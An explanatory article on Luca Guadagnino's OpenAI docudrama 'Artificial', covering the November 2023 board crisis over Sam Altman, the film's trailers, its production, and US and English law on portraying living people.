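# Luca Guadagnino's film "Artificial" and its trailers: how Sam Altman and Elon Musk are portrayed

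## OpenAI, the people portrayed and the five days in November 2023

"Artificial" is a comic drama about OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the five days in November 2023 when its board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. Luca Guadagnino, the Italian director of *Call Me by Your Name* and *Challengers*, directed it from a screenplay by Simon Rich. The film is a docudrama, so it portrays real people and events but invents dialogue and scenes. ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026) covered its premiere at the New York Film Festival in October 2026. Neon, the US distributor, opens it in selected cinemas on 25 December.

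The story reaches back well before 2023. Flickering Myth's *Andrew Garfield is OpenAI’s Sam Altman in trailer for Luca Guadagnino’s Artificial* describes the subject as the company's rise and the battle over who should control it. That battle is hard to understand without knowing that in 2023 a charity's directors ran OpenAI and its investors had no vote, an arrangement almost no other large technology company shared.

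### A charity with investors

OpenAI's founders announced it on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. OpenAI (2015) described its aim as advancing AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to earn a financial return. Altman and Elon Musk were co-chairs. Ilya Sutskever ran the research and Greg Brockman was chief technology officer. Donors including Altman, Brockman, Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud-computing arm pledged $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years.

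They hoped to build what is now called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so AI would have to surpass people at paid work rather than match them at intellectual work. It also says that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own, and the directors of an ordinary company owe it to the company and its shareholders. In the Charter, OpenAI even promised that if another safety-minded project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

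By March 2019 the founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, far more than donors were likely to give, and a nonprofit has no shares to sell. They therefore created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could hold stakes in it, but their returns were capped. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Everything above the cap went to the nonprofit.

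The founders kept the new company under the control of the nonprofit's board and allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors and employees also signed agreements that the duty to the Charter came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake.

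Microsoft invested on those terms. By November 2023 it had put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Fortune (2023), and had built the technology into products across its range. It owned a minority stake in the capped-profit company but had no seat on the board that controlled it. As a result, Confino (2023) explained, the directors did not answer to shareholders, and Microsoft could not tell them what to do. When OpenAI argued for a new structure in December 2024, it complained that the existing one did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission.

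Three directors left OpenAI's board during 2023, and by November six remained. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were outsiders with no equity in the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The bylaws allowed a majority to remove any director without warning or a formal meeting. The three outsiders needed one insider to form a majority, and Sutskever joined them.

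OpenAI replaced this structure in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is a public benefit corporation with conventional shares, of which the Foundation owns 26% and Microsoft roughly 27%. The Foundation still appoints the corporation's directors, so the nonprofit remains formally in charge, but the film's plot depends on the older rules.

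### The people and the actors

| Person | Position in November 2023 | Actor |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive and director of OpenAI | Andrew Garfield |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist and director of OpenAI | Yura Borisov |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer of OpenAI | Monica Barbaro |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chairman of its board | Cooper Hoffman |
| Elon Musk | No post at OpenAI; head of Tesla and SpaceX | Ike Barinholtz |
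| Geoffrey Hinton | No post at OpenAI; retired from Google that May | Mark Rylance |

Altman was 38 at the time of the firing. Before becoming OpenAI's chief executive in 2019, he was president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches start-ups. Brockman was chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe before joining OpenAI. Murati, who was born in Albania, had worked on products at Tesla and at Leap Motion, a maker of hand-tracking devices. She joined OpenAI in 2018 and led the development of ChatGPT.

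Sutskever, the scientist among the founders, was born in the Soviet Union and took his doctorate at the University of Toronto under Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, the technique behind nearly all current AI. In 2012 he, Hinton and a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, built AlexNet, an image-recognition program whose success persuaded much of the field to take up neural networks. Hinton is connected to the story through Sutskever, who helped to fire Altman.

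Musk co-founded OpenAI and left its board in February 2018, more than five years before Altman's firing. Any scene that shows him working at OpenAI must therefore be set in the company's early years or be invented. *New 'Artificial' trailer* (Heath, 2026) also lists Jason Schwartzman in the wider cast.

### From Friday noon to Tuesday night

Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023) reports that one of OpenAI's co-founders texted Altman on the evening of Thursday 16 November, asking him to join a video call the next day. The board reportedly contacted Murati that Thursday and arranged for her to take over.

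The call took place on Friday at about noon San Francisco time. CNN (2023) reported that Sutskever had arranged it and that most of the board attended. The directors told Altman that he was out and that the news would soon be public. Within half an hour they had also told Brockman, who was not on the first call, that he was losing his seat on the board. OpenAI published the announcement at around 12.30. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in the company, learned of the decision about a minute before the announcement.

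The board said in a public statement (OpenAI, 2023) that a "deliberative review process" had found that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It said this had hindered its work and that it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. The directors gave no example, and reporters and lawyers have been trying to establish why they acted ever since. The directors named Murati interim chief executive and promised a formal search for a permanent one. They also said Brockman would step down as chairman but remain an employee, reporting to the chief executive. They had evidently not settled this with him, since he quit that evening. Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, also resigned.

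By Saturday, the decision to fire Altman was already in doubt. Microsoft put out a statement supporting Murati and her team, but less than a day after the firing, reporters were hearing that Altman and other departing staff were thinking about starting their own company, and that the board was considering asking him back.

On Sunday 19 November Altman returned to OpenAI's offices on a guest badge to negotiate. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, reportedly mediated. Altman wanted his job back and a board seat for Microsoft, and CNN reported that the directors had until 5 p.m. to agree. They did not agree, but looked for another chief executive and late that night chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Murati, who had tried to bring Altman and Brockman back while she was briefly in charge, returned to her old post.

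Nadella answered within hours. Around midnight he announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues" (Good Morning America, 2023), would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. Altman reposted the announcement, adding "the mission continues". The offer changed the balance of the dispute more than any argument about governance could have, because Microsoft could hire OpenAI's staff even though it had no vote on the board.

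The staff saw this too. On the morning of Monday 20 November they published an open letter to the board, and Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed its demands. The board was to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and reinstate Altman and Brockman, and then all the current directors were to resign. Taylor is a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Hurd, a former congressman, had sat on OpenAI's board until earlier that year. If the board refused, the signatories might leave for Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for them all.

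The employees wrote in their letter that the directors had told the company's leadership that letting OpenAI be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The remark was at least arguable because OpenAI's odd legal structure made humanity its first duty, though a director of a normal company could not easily have defended it. The employees plainly found it intolerable.

Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reported about 500 signatures at first and more than 700 by the afternoon. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Other accounts give 745, which is also about 97% of the workforce.

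The most surprising name on the letter was Sutskever's, because he had convened the call on Friday. On Monday he said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the firing, and signed a demand for his own resignation from the board. That left D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner holding out. Shear, the new chief executive, promised on his first day to hire an independent investigator to look into the events that led to the firing. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI, he also threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

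Talks went on through Tuesday 21 November. Murati posted a photograph of herself at Altman's house with Altman, Brockman and others, captioned "still working on it…". During the talks, OpenAI released ChatGPT's voice feature to users of the free version. Just after 10 p.m. Pacific time, the company announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. It was already Wednesday 22 November on the US east coast, so accounts differ on the date. The announcement came about 106 hours after the Friday call. In that time OpenAI had two interim chief executives, Murati for roughly two days and then Shear for roughly two more.

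### The terms of the return

Neither side got everything it wanted. The staff had demanded that every director leave, but D'Angelo, who had voted for the firing, stayed. The new "initial" board had two other members, Taylor as chair and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but, for the time being, not their board seats. Altman also accepted an investigation into his conduct.

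On Sunday, Altman had sought a board seat for Microsoft. The company instead got an observer, who could attend board meetings but not vote. This was still more than it had on Friday, when it learned of the firing a minute before the public did.

Altman's reinstatement became official on 29 November (Metz, 2023, *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*). OpenAI published the messages that he and Taylor sent to staff that day. Altman wrote that he loved and respected Sutskever and harboured "zero ill will" towards him, and that the two were discussing how Sutskever could keep working at the company. He also thanked Toner and McCauley. He told staff that no employees had left in the end and that the three researchers who resigned on the first night were back.

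In his message, Taylor promised to recruit more directors, strengthen the company's governance and set up a committee to oversee an independent review of what had happened. The committee consisted of Taylor and Summers, who had both joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. On 8 December Taylor announced that they had chosen two lawyers from WilmerHale to carry out the review.

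## What the September teaser and the November trailer show

Neon has released two trailers for "Artificial" that give quite different impressions of the film. The teaser of 8 September 2026 plays like horror. Altman drives to a remote house, goes down to a bunker full of guns and talks calmly about countries falling. In the full trailer of 18 November, he is likeable at first, and the bunker appears later.

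### The teaser

Altman arrives at an isolated property in a sleek, expensive sports car, which The A.V. Club's *Andrew Garfield plots the fall of countries in the Artificial teaser* compared to the Batmobile. ABC Audio (2026) called the property an "idyllic cabin on the water", while Film Stories' *Artificial* described it as a cross between a country retreat and an armed bunker. Both descriptions fit, because the bunker is hidden inside the retreat.

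Out's *Andrew Garfield gives us the creeps in Luca Guadadgino's Artificial* has the fullest account of the compound scene. Altman walks into the compound, where shirtless men in swimming briefs are chatting and relaxing. He carries a large backpack deep into the building, to a blue-lit vault with heavy weapons behind glass, and unpacks it. The article identifies the contents as "the machine" described in the voice-over. That is probably a guess, since ChatGPT runs in data centres, not on a portable device. Esquire Singapore's *The Artificial Teaser Is Like The Social Network Meets Ex Machina* (2026) also mentions underground tunnels and terraria, which are glass cases for plants or small animals. The A.V. Club also brings up *Ex Machina*, a 2014 film about a technology billionaire who builds intelligent robots in a secluded house.

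Voiceover accompanies these images. ABC Audio reports that Altman asks, "What is the image of the future that you see?" A speaker also announces "a machine that will solve the world's problems", but the outlets disagree about who it is. Out attributes the line to Garfield, while The A.V. Club attributes it to an unnamed offscreen voice and suggests that one of the voices in the teaser might be Barinholtz's Musk. If the speaker is Altman, he moves from a boast to a warning within seconds; otherwise, the teaser contrasts someone else's optimism with Altman's much darker view.

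Altman speaks the darker lines. He says that "we opened Pandora's box together" and that the future is inevitable, then predicts, "Countries will fall. Industries are gonna collapse." He adds that he and his unseen listener "get to be the ones" to shepherd people into the new world.

After this speech the teaser speeds up into a montage. Esquire Singapore listed beach parties, dinners with colleagues, private planes, a sunlit office, car journeys through San Francisco and programmers writing code on see-through surfaces, all shown without context. Barbaro's Murati and Borisov's Sutskever appear in close-up. Out also reported Garfield screaming and some violence, without saying who was hurting whom. In the last shot Out described, Altman walks away from the camera and says, almost in a whisper, "I'm so excited to see it."

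In the film, that last line may well not be an answer to the question about the future, although it sounds like one here. Film Stories took the voice-over to be soundbites from elsewhere in the story, and an editor can easily join a question from one scene to a reply from another.

The music adds to the dread. Engadget's *The first trailer for the Sam Altman biopic is damn creepy* called it "harrowing" and found Garfield's delivery robotic. Film Stories thought Neon had edited and scored the teaser like a horror movie. Damon Albarn, the singer of Blur, composed the film's score, according to Screen Daily, but the music in the teaser may not be his, since distributors often use other music in trailers.

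### The full trailer

The full trailer runs for at least 1 minute 56 seconds, based on the time stamp on a still that Flickering Myth published. The A.V. Club's *Andrew Garfield makes Sam Altman almost charming in full Artificial trailer* says that Altman at first has a "puckish grin" and talks about a dangerous technology in a relaxed, charismatic way, but that his casualness soon looks like "a frightening breach of public trust". A bunker then appears, which made the writer wonder what Altman expects to happen to himself or to everyone else.

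Both trailers show the bunker, but at different points. The teaser includes it in the audience's introduction to Altman, so what he says about the future sounds sinister from the start. The full trailer shows it after the audience has had time to like him, and there it suggests that he has been more worried in private than in public.

Kornits (2026), in the Australian film magazine FilmInk's *Trailer*, told readers who already found AI scary to wait until they saw Garfield's Altman, Barinholtz's Musk and "whoever Zeke is" (a character played by Jason Schwartzman). This one-line joke doesn't describe what the characters do or say, but it suggests that Musk is more noticeable in the trailer than in the teaser, where The A.V. Club was unsure whether it had heard his voice.

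It is harder to tell whom Zeke represents. No one named Zeke was on OpenAI's board in November 2023 or among the executives and researchers most prominent in the crisis. He could be invented, a blend of several people, or a real person under another name, all of which are common in docudramas.

The official synopsis also changed between the two trailers. The September version, which Karlston (2026) printed in *'Artificial' Trailer* on the site ScreenAge Wasteland, was a single sentence about a five-day leadership crisis in which OpenAI fired and reinstated Altman. The version Karlston printed with the full trailer does not mention the firing. In it, a computer scientist and Geoffrey Hinton make a breakthrough that they believe will change humanity. Altman, Musk and other Silicon Valley figures then "race to become part of their vision", and a fight follows over who should control the technology.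 Neon now calls the subject "a two decade artificial intelligence arms race".

The unnamed scientist is presumably Sutskever, and the breakthrough may be AlexNet, from 2012. If so, part of the story takes place before OpenAI existed. That would give the film room to include Musk, who had left OpenAI long before Altman was fired. It would also show Altman coming late to science that other people had started, whereas a viewer who had seen only the teaser could easily think he invented the machine.

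The new synopsis reveals more of the story than the teaser did. The teaser's montage shows how the characters live, but accounts of it mention no boardroom scene, dismissal or staff revolt. Outlets that explained the firing drew on the real events or on Neon's description of the film.

### Is Altman a villain?

Many outlets that covered the teaser saw a villain in it, or came close. The A.V. Club described a "Bond villain vibe". Lainey Gossip welcomed a run of films that make plain "who are the heroes and villains of this era", and put technology leaders firmly among the villains. Esquire Singapore quoted Matthew Belloni, a film journalist who had read the script. On his podcast in July, Belloni called it "not a flattering portrait of Sam Altman" and said it was like *The Social Network*, the 2010 film about the founding of Facebook, but with people who "could potentially end the world".

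The setting is the main reason to see Altman as a villain. Audiences expect a secret vault, a wall of guns, cold blue light and a ridiculous car of a man who plans to destroy the world. His words are more ambiguous. "Countries will fall" is a prediction rather than a threat, and shepherding people through an upheaval could even be a kind aim. Lainey Gossip paraphrased him as believing that AI will bring down society and being pleased to "capitalize on it", but he does not mention money in the lines that the outlets quoted.

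Even so, the teaser's Altman expects a catastrophe he has helped to cause, assumes he should be in charge afterwards, and is excited. A decent person who believed countries were about to fall would presumably try to prevent it, or at least sound sorry. Altman's vanity and recklessness therefore make him frightening, though nothing in the accounts of the teaser shows him wishing anyone harm.

The A.V. Club qualified its description of Altman as "almost charming" by repeating "almost" in italics and suggesting that the charm was probably Garfield's. Its two judgements, published ten weeks apart about different trailers, are compatible, since a villain can be charming for the first half-minute. Kornits, who watched the full trailer, still put Altman first on a list of things scarier than AI.

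Garfield's role in *The Social Network* probably helps with the charm. He played Eduardo Saverin, the friend and early investor whom Mark Zuckerberg pushes out of Facebook, so many viewers have already felt sorry for him in a story about a technology company. Out quoted an online comment that he looked as though he was "back in The Social Network with the baby face". In the Inverse article *Artificial Is Shaping Up To Be The Social Network Sequel We Deserve*, Johnston saw *Artificial* as the film's true successor, ahead of *The Social Reckoning*, the official follow-up by the original's screenwriter, Aaron Sorkin, but admitted that it is hard to judge a movie by its trailer.

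### Where the comedy went

Neon describes "Artificial" as a comedy-drama, and its writer, Simon Rich, is a humorist who used to write for *Saturday Night Live*. The teaser gives little sign of comedy. TechRadar's *'I am so excited to see it'* found its tone "unusually sinister" for a film billed as a comedy-drama. Lainey Gossip had expected Rich and Guadagnino to skewer Altman, but thought the teaser looked like a classic autumn prestige drama.

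One explanation is that the distributor left out the jokes. A scream with no scene around it looks like horror even if it is funny in context. Another explanation, which may also be true, is that the film itself became less funny. Dark Horizons' *First Trailer* reported that the film went through reshoots and ended up "markedly darker" than the original script.

Barinholtz's casting suggests a comic Musk. He spent years on the sketch show *MADtv* and won an Emmy in 2026. Lainey Gossip expected him to do "something deranged and/or scathing" with Musk, but based that prediction on his career, not on the teaser. Kornits did not mention whether Barinholtz's Musk is funny.

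The first audience saw the finished film at the New York Film Festival on 5 October. Early reactions to the teaser came from people who had seen perhaps a couple of minutes of footage, and Belloni was judging a script that may have changed. Festival audiences are much better placed to judge how funny the film is, how large Musk's part is and whether Altman moves from charm to menace, since the order of shots in a trailer doesn't show the order of scenes in the film.

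### Christmas Day, then 8 January

Neon plans to open the film in a limited number of US cinemas on Friday 25 December and everywhere else two weeks later. Screen Daily called the first date an "awards-qualifying slot". Films qualify for the Oscars by the calendar year in which they open, so a Christmas release is just early enough for "Artificial" to compete as a 2026 film. When Neon bought the film in June, it said that "Artificial will compete in this year's Oscar race".

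The film opens in wide release on Friday 8 January 2027. Karlston gave that date, and so did Neon in the title of the full trailer, which is preserved in the file name of Flickering Myth's still and ends "In Select Theaters Christmas Day Everywhere January 8". The A.V. Club gave 10 January, but that is a Sunday, and American distributors normally open films on Fridays. The film opens in the UK and Ireland on 22 January, according to The Movie Waffler's *First Trailer for Luca Guadagnino’s ARTIFICIAL, Starring Andrew Garfield* (2026).

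Neon announced the two-stage release along with the teaser, but titled the video "In Theaters Christmas Day". This may be why Esquire Singapore reported a wide release at Christmas. *Andrew Garfield's Sam Altman Wants to Change the World* (Knapp, 2026) correctly described the Christmas opening as limited.

The trailers suit the two stages fairly well. The teaser came out four weeks before the New York premiere, when critics and awards voters were deciding what to watch for, and Lainey Gossip read it as a bid for prizes. The full trailer arrived five weeks before Christmas with a longer synopsis and a more likeable lead, which should help it reach people who have never heard of OpenAI's board. Neon has not explained its marketing choices, and a short, moody teaser followed by a fuller trailer is a common way to market a film.

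## How the film was made, and the law on portraying living people

The trade press reported in early June 2025 that Guadagnino was in talks to direct "Artificial". Filming began on 30 July and had finished by October. Nearly everyone the film portrays is alive, and Altman and Musk could easily afford to sue, but under US law the filmmakers did not need permission from either man.

### A script that studios turned down

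Simon Rich wrote the screenplay before Guadagnino joined the project. In July 2025, Belloni reported for the news site Puck that the script had circulated among several major studios for months, according to the summary in Dark Horizons' *More Details On Guadagnino’s “Artificial” Film*. The studios turned it down, and one insider called it "dull". The complaint is understandable, because much of the real crisis consisted of video calls, public statements and a petition.

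World of Reel suggested that Rich himself may have made studios hesitate. He created the surreal sitcom *Man Seeking Woman* and wrote *An American Pickle*, in which Seth Rogen time-travels. Executives have sometimes thought his work too stylised or slight for a big production. Amazon MGM's head of film, Courtenay Valenti, secured the project anyway, with David Heyman, the producer of the *Harry Potter* films, already attached.

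The drafts that Belloni described were about Sutskever, an idealistic scientist who is used, pushed aside and finally betrayed by Altman, his "power hungry friend", and by the greed of Silicon Valley. Musk appears in only a handful of scenes. Neon's November synopsis, which begins with an unnamed computer scientist, is closer to that story than the teaser is. But the drafts were early, and Dark Horizons expected rewrites and changes by Guadagnino.

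### Why the makers hurried

Guadagnino took on *Artificial* after *Sgt. Rock*, a war film he had been preparing based on a DC comic, fell through. The A.V. Club's *Luca Guadagnino reportedly sets real Artificial movie about OpenAI* cites Deadline's sources, who said that he wanted another film he could start before the year was out and considered several projects before choosing this one. The article also warns that he often announces films he never makes, including a *Brideshead Revisited* with Andrew Garfield.

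Amazon MGM also fast-tracked the film for a summer shoot in San Francisco and Italy, according to Dazed, which cited the Hollywood Reporter. OpenAI replaced the corporate structure at the centre of the plot in October 2025, the month filming ended, so a slower production would have risked seeming dated.

The film was cast on a tight schedule. Garfield, who had just starred in Guadagnino's *After the Hunt*, officially signed on in mid-July, about two weeks before shooting began. Hoffman, Schwartzman and Barinholtz also joined that month, as rehearsals were starting in Italy. Trade papers announced Billie Lourd, Zosia Mamet and Chris O'Dowd in August, after shooting had started, and Rylance in September. Some of them may have agreed earlier, since studios choose when to announce a deal.

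### San Francisco, Turin and the edit

The reported budget was $40 million. *The Social Network* cost about the same in 2010, when the money went further.

Filming began in Dolores Park in San Francisco and later moved to Turin. Pinkvilla's *Andrew Garfield Turns into Sam Altman As He Films For Artificial* also listed the Marina District and a well-known local restaurant among the locations, and reported filming outside Altman's house. In The People's Movies' *Guadagnino “Unsurprised” At Amazon Dropping New AI Movie*, Guadagnino described homeless people and people living with fentanyl addiction in San Francisco while "wonderful, silent, self-driving cars glided past them", and called this the perfect image of his theme. His remark suggests that he wanted to make a film about what the technology industry does to the people around it, since the story doesn't need street scenes to explain who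 controlled OpenAI's board.

Guadagnino seems to have left the tone open while he shot. Monica Barbaro, who plays Murati, said on the podcast *Happy Sad Confused* that he would call the film a "madcap comedy" one day and "a horror story" the next. After seeing a cut, she thought it was both, and she told the host that the tone was not confused, according to The Playlist's *Monica Barbaro Says Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificial’ Is Both A “Madcap Comedy”*. Her account makes it seem less likely that Neon's marketing department invented the horror in the teaser. The reshoots, which reportedly darkened the film, probably pushed it further toward horror.

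By March 2026 Damon Albarn was writing the score, his first for Guadagnino. In recent years the director has usually worked with Trent Reznor and Atticus Ross, who won an Oscar for *The Social Network*. Hiring them for another film about a technology founder, again with Garfield in the cast, would have invited even more comparison with that film. *Artificial* was in the last stages of post-production that June, when Amazon MGM gave it up.

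### How Garfield prepared

Garfield worked from the script and the public record. Hiru News reported that he told Esquire UK he had used "court transcripts and interviews and research" and had never met Altman. He also made no attempt to get in touch. He told Variety that he had neither a phone number nor an email address for Altman, according to *Andrew Garfield didn't contact Sam Altman ahead of portrayal in Artificial*, though he said he would be curious to talk if Altman ever wanted to. Garfield disputes Altman's story of running into him on the set, according to *Andrew Garfield Disputes Sam Altman's Story About Meeting on 'Artificial' Set* (Welch, 2026).

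At the New York premiere, Garfield said he had spent two to three months watching and listening to Altman. Garfield's name first surfaced in June, only eight weeks before the shoot, so he must have started at about that time or continued during filming. *Artificial star Andrew Garfield tells what he really thinks about Sam Altman* quotes him recalling that Altman, testifying to Congress, at first seemed honest, transparent and "incredibly charming", and was even asking for regulation. Then, he said, "we learn more about a person". The full trailer presents the same change of mind in about two minutes.

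By the time he was promoting the film, Garfield was openly hostile to the technology. He said it was doing great damage to "the soul of humanity" (The Playlist, *Andrew Garfield, Who Plays Sam Altman In ‘Artificial,’ Says OpenAI/Tech Is Doing*, 2026). His research reportedly left him "a bit scared", and he stopped using ChatGPT (AsiaOne, *Andrew Garfield stopped using ChatGPT after playing OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman*, 2026). He described Altman as a "modern emperor" who feels he is the right leader for the moment (Italiano, *Andrew Garfield On Playing Sam Altman*, 2026).

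Garfield has been careful about what he claims to know of Altman. On the podcast *SmartLess* he said that he knew nothing about "the interior of his soul" and called the part "an interpretation of this person". He told Variety that he was playing the version of Altman in Rich's script. At the premiere he mentioned the research and the footage and added, "and then there's your own imagination". He was also "really scared" of a backlash, PinkNews reported in *Andrew Garfield ‘really scared’ of backlash to playing Sam Altman* (2026).

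Film-makers have to invent a good deal to show Altman at home, on the phone and alone during a boardroom fight, because interviews and testimony record how he talks when he knows that people are listening. Barbaro called the actors' task "heavily research-based" but said that the film's claims about living people made the material "really challenging". The law gives film-makers a lot of room to invent private scenes.

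### Why nobody had to ask Altman

Two kinds of legal claim could in principle stop a film about a living person. One is the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name and likeness. For example, a company that put Altman's face on a cereal box without his permission would have to pay him. The other is defamation, which covers false statements of fact that damage someone's reputation.

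The right of publicity barely restricts films. The leading California case is *de Havilland v. FX Networks*, which a state appeal court decided in March 2018. Olivia de Havilland, a star of *Gone with the Wind*, was 100 when she sued over *Feud*, a television series about Bette Davis and Joan Crawford in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her. FX had not asked her permission or paid her. The trial judge let the case go ahead, but the appeal court threw it out because the First Amendment protects portrayals of real people in films, books and plays. The court said that a person portrayed in such a work, famous or unknown, "does not own history" and cannot veto the portrayal. The California Supreme Court declined to review the decision, and so did the US Supreme Court in January 2019.

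De Havilland pointed out that producers often pay the people they portray. The judges replied that producers may have practical reasons to pay, such as gaining access to someone's memories, but that the Constitution doesn't require it. A "life rights" contract also usually includes a promise not to sue, which insurers like. California courts extend the same protection to advertisements for a protected film, so Neon could show Garfield as Altman in a trailer without asking Altman's permission.

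### Actual malice

Defamation is the more serious risk, and the main protection against it comes from a court case that arose from the civil rights movement. In 1960 the New York Times printed an advertisement that criticised the police in Montgomery, Alabama, and got several details wrong. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued, and an Alabama jury awarded him $500,000. The US Supreme Court overturned the award in 1964, holding in *New York Times v. Sullivan* that a public official must prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Three years later the court extended the rule to public figures, which Altman and Musk plainly are.

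Actual malice concerns what the publisher believed about the truth of a statement, not spite. Even if Garfield thinks Altman is a menace and Rich set out to make him look terrible, that alone would not meet the test. A later ruling defined recklessness as publishing despite serious doubts about the truth. The person suing must also prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

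A screenwriter who makes up a conversation knows that it never took place. The *de Havilland* court said that writing fiction about a real person is still not actual malice in itself, because viewers know that docudramas invent dialogue. *Feud* contained an interview that de Havilland never gave, and a scene in which she calls her sister, the actress Joan Fontaine, a "bitch". She had actually called her a "dragon lady", which the judges thought was close enough. De Havilland would have had to show that FX intended viewers to believe something false and defamatory, or recklessly ignored the chance that they would.

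The ruling would help the makers of "Artificial" less in one respect, because the judges found the portrayal of de Havilland overwhelmingly positive, and nobody has described Garfield's portrayal of Altman that way.

### Where the protection runs out

*Baby Reindeer*, a 2024 Netflix series by the Scottish comedian Richard Gadd, is about a woman called Martha who stalks him. Its first episode includes the line "This is a true story." Viewers soon identified Fiona Harvey, a Scottish lawyer, as the model for Martha, although the series never names her. Martha is a convicted stalker who goes to prison. Harvey, who says she has never been convicted of anything, sued Netflix in California for at least $170 million.

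In September 2024 Judge R. Gary Klausner let Harvey's defamation claim proceed. He accepted that her alleged conduct towards Gadd was bad, but saw a major difference between stalking someone and being convicted of it. He also considered the opening line, which invited viewers to believe what followed. He dismissed her right-of-publicity claim, so Netflix did not face trial for portraying her without permission. Netflix appealed to the federal appeals court for the western states, and Klausner put the trial on hold. The appeal was pending in early 2025.

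Unlike Altman, Harvey could argue that she was a private person until the series came out, and private people generally have to prove only carelessness. The case of Linda Fairstein, a former New York prosecutor and a public figure, is a better guide to Altman's chances. She sued over another Netflix drama, *When They See Us* (2019), which blamed her for much of the wrongful prosecution of five teenagers. In 2023 a federal judge ruled that a jury could find actual malice in several scenes, because there was evidence that the makers had chosen her as the villain and then attributed actions and opinions to her that their own research did not support. The parties settled in June 2024, just before trial. Netflix gave $1 million to a charity for wrongly convicted people and moved a disclaimer to the start of each episode, but paid Fairstein nothing.

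Her case suggests that filmmakers can face legal risk when they make a living person the villain. It also suggests that research can help them in court, provided that the script stays reasonably close to it.

Changing a person's name also helps protect film-makers. In *The Wolf of Wall Street*, a character called Nicky Koskoff resembled Andrew Greene, who had worked at the brokerage in the story. Greene sued Paramount and lost. In 2020 a federal appeals court agreed that the film-makers did not expect viewers to take Koskoff for Greene, because they had combined several people in the character, invented his name and added a disclaimer. If Schwartzman's Zeke is a blend of real people, the same reasoning would protect the makers of "Artificial".

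### The room full of guns

The vault scene in the teaser is a good test case. Strange (2026), in *Amazon Buried the ChatGPT Movie Months After Its $50 Billion Deal*, describes Garfield's Altman passing through a security gateway and opening a laptop in a room lined with high-end assault weapons. Suppose that Rich or Guadagnino invented the room and Altman sued.

Altman could easily show that the scene is about him, since the film uses his name. He would also have to show that it conveys something factual and damaging. Owning guns is legal and, to many Americans, respectable, but California bans private possession of most assault weapons. His best argument is probably that the scene shows him committing a crime, which would depend on viewers taking the house to be in California and the arsenal to be real.

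A defamation claim would then face the defence that the portrayal is substantially true. US courts do not require every detail to be accurate if the gist is true. In a 2016 New Yorker profile by Tad Friend, Altman listed guns, gold and gas masks among his supplies for a catastrophe, and mentioned land in Big Sur, on the Californian coast, that he could fly to. A wall of rifles exaggerates what he said, but a court might well decide that the exaggeration does little extra harm to his reputation.

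Actual malice would be even harder to prove, because Altman would need evidence that the makers wanted audiences to believe this particular room was real, or didn't care whether they did. The lighting and the weapons behind glass come from spy films, and The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* (2026) says the film plays him as a "manipulative Bond villain". Few people would take a Bond villain's lair as fact. On these facts he would very probably lose, and California's law against suits that punish free speech could make him pay the other side's legal fees.

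A quieter scene could be a greater legal risk. If the film showed Altman forging a document or lying to the board about a specific safety test, in a realistic office with a caption giving the date, viewers might well believe it. If nothing in the filmmakers' research supported the scene either, the case would start to resemble Fairstein's.

Distributors normally insure against such claims, and insurers expect a lawyer to review the script and ask for a source for anything risky. A powerful subject can also pressure a studio without going to court, especially if the two do business. Altman says he had nothing to do with Amazon's decision to drop the film (Welch, 2026, *Sam Altman Insists He Had Nothing to Do With Amazon’s Decision*).

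The makers have less protection in Britain, where the film opens on 22 January. English law has no actual malice rule. A claimant must show serious harm to their reputation, but the film-makers must then usually prove that what they said was true or establish another defence, such as public interest. Heyman's company, Heyday Films, is British, so it could not easily argue that England was the wrong place to sue it. Under a 2010 US law, American courts will not enforce a foreign libel judgment that falls short of First Amendment standards. That law protects Neon's money in the United States but not Heyday's in London.

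## Why Amazon dropped the film and how Neon came to release it

Amazon MGM paid for "Artificial" but confirmed on 19 June 2026 that it would not release the film. Amazon had agreed in February to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and many people in Hollywood concluded that it gave up the film to protect that investment. This explanation is plausible but unproven.

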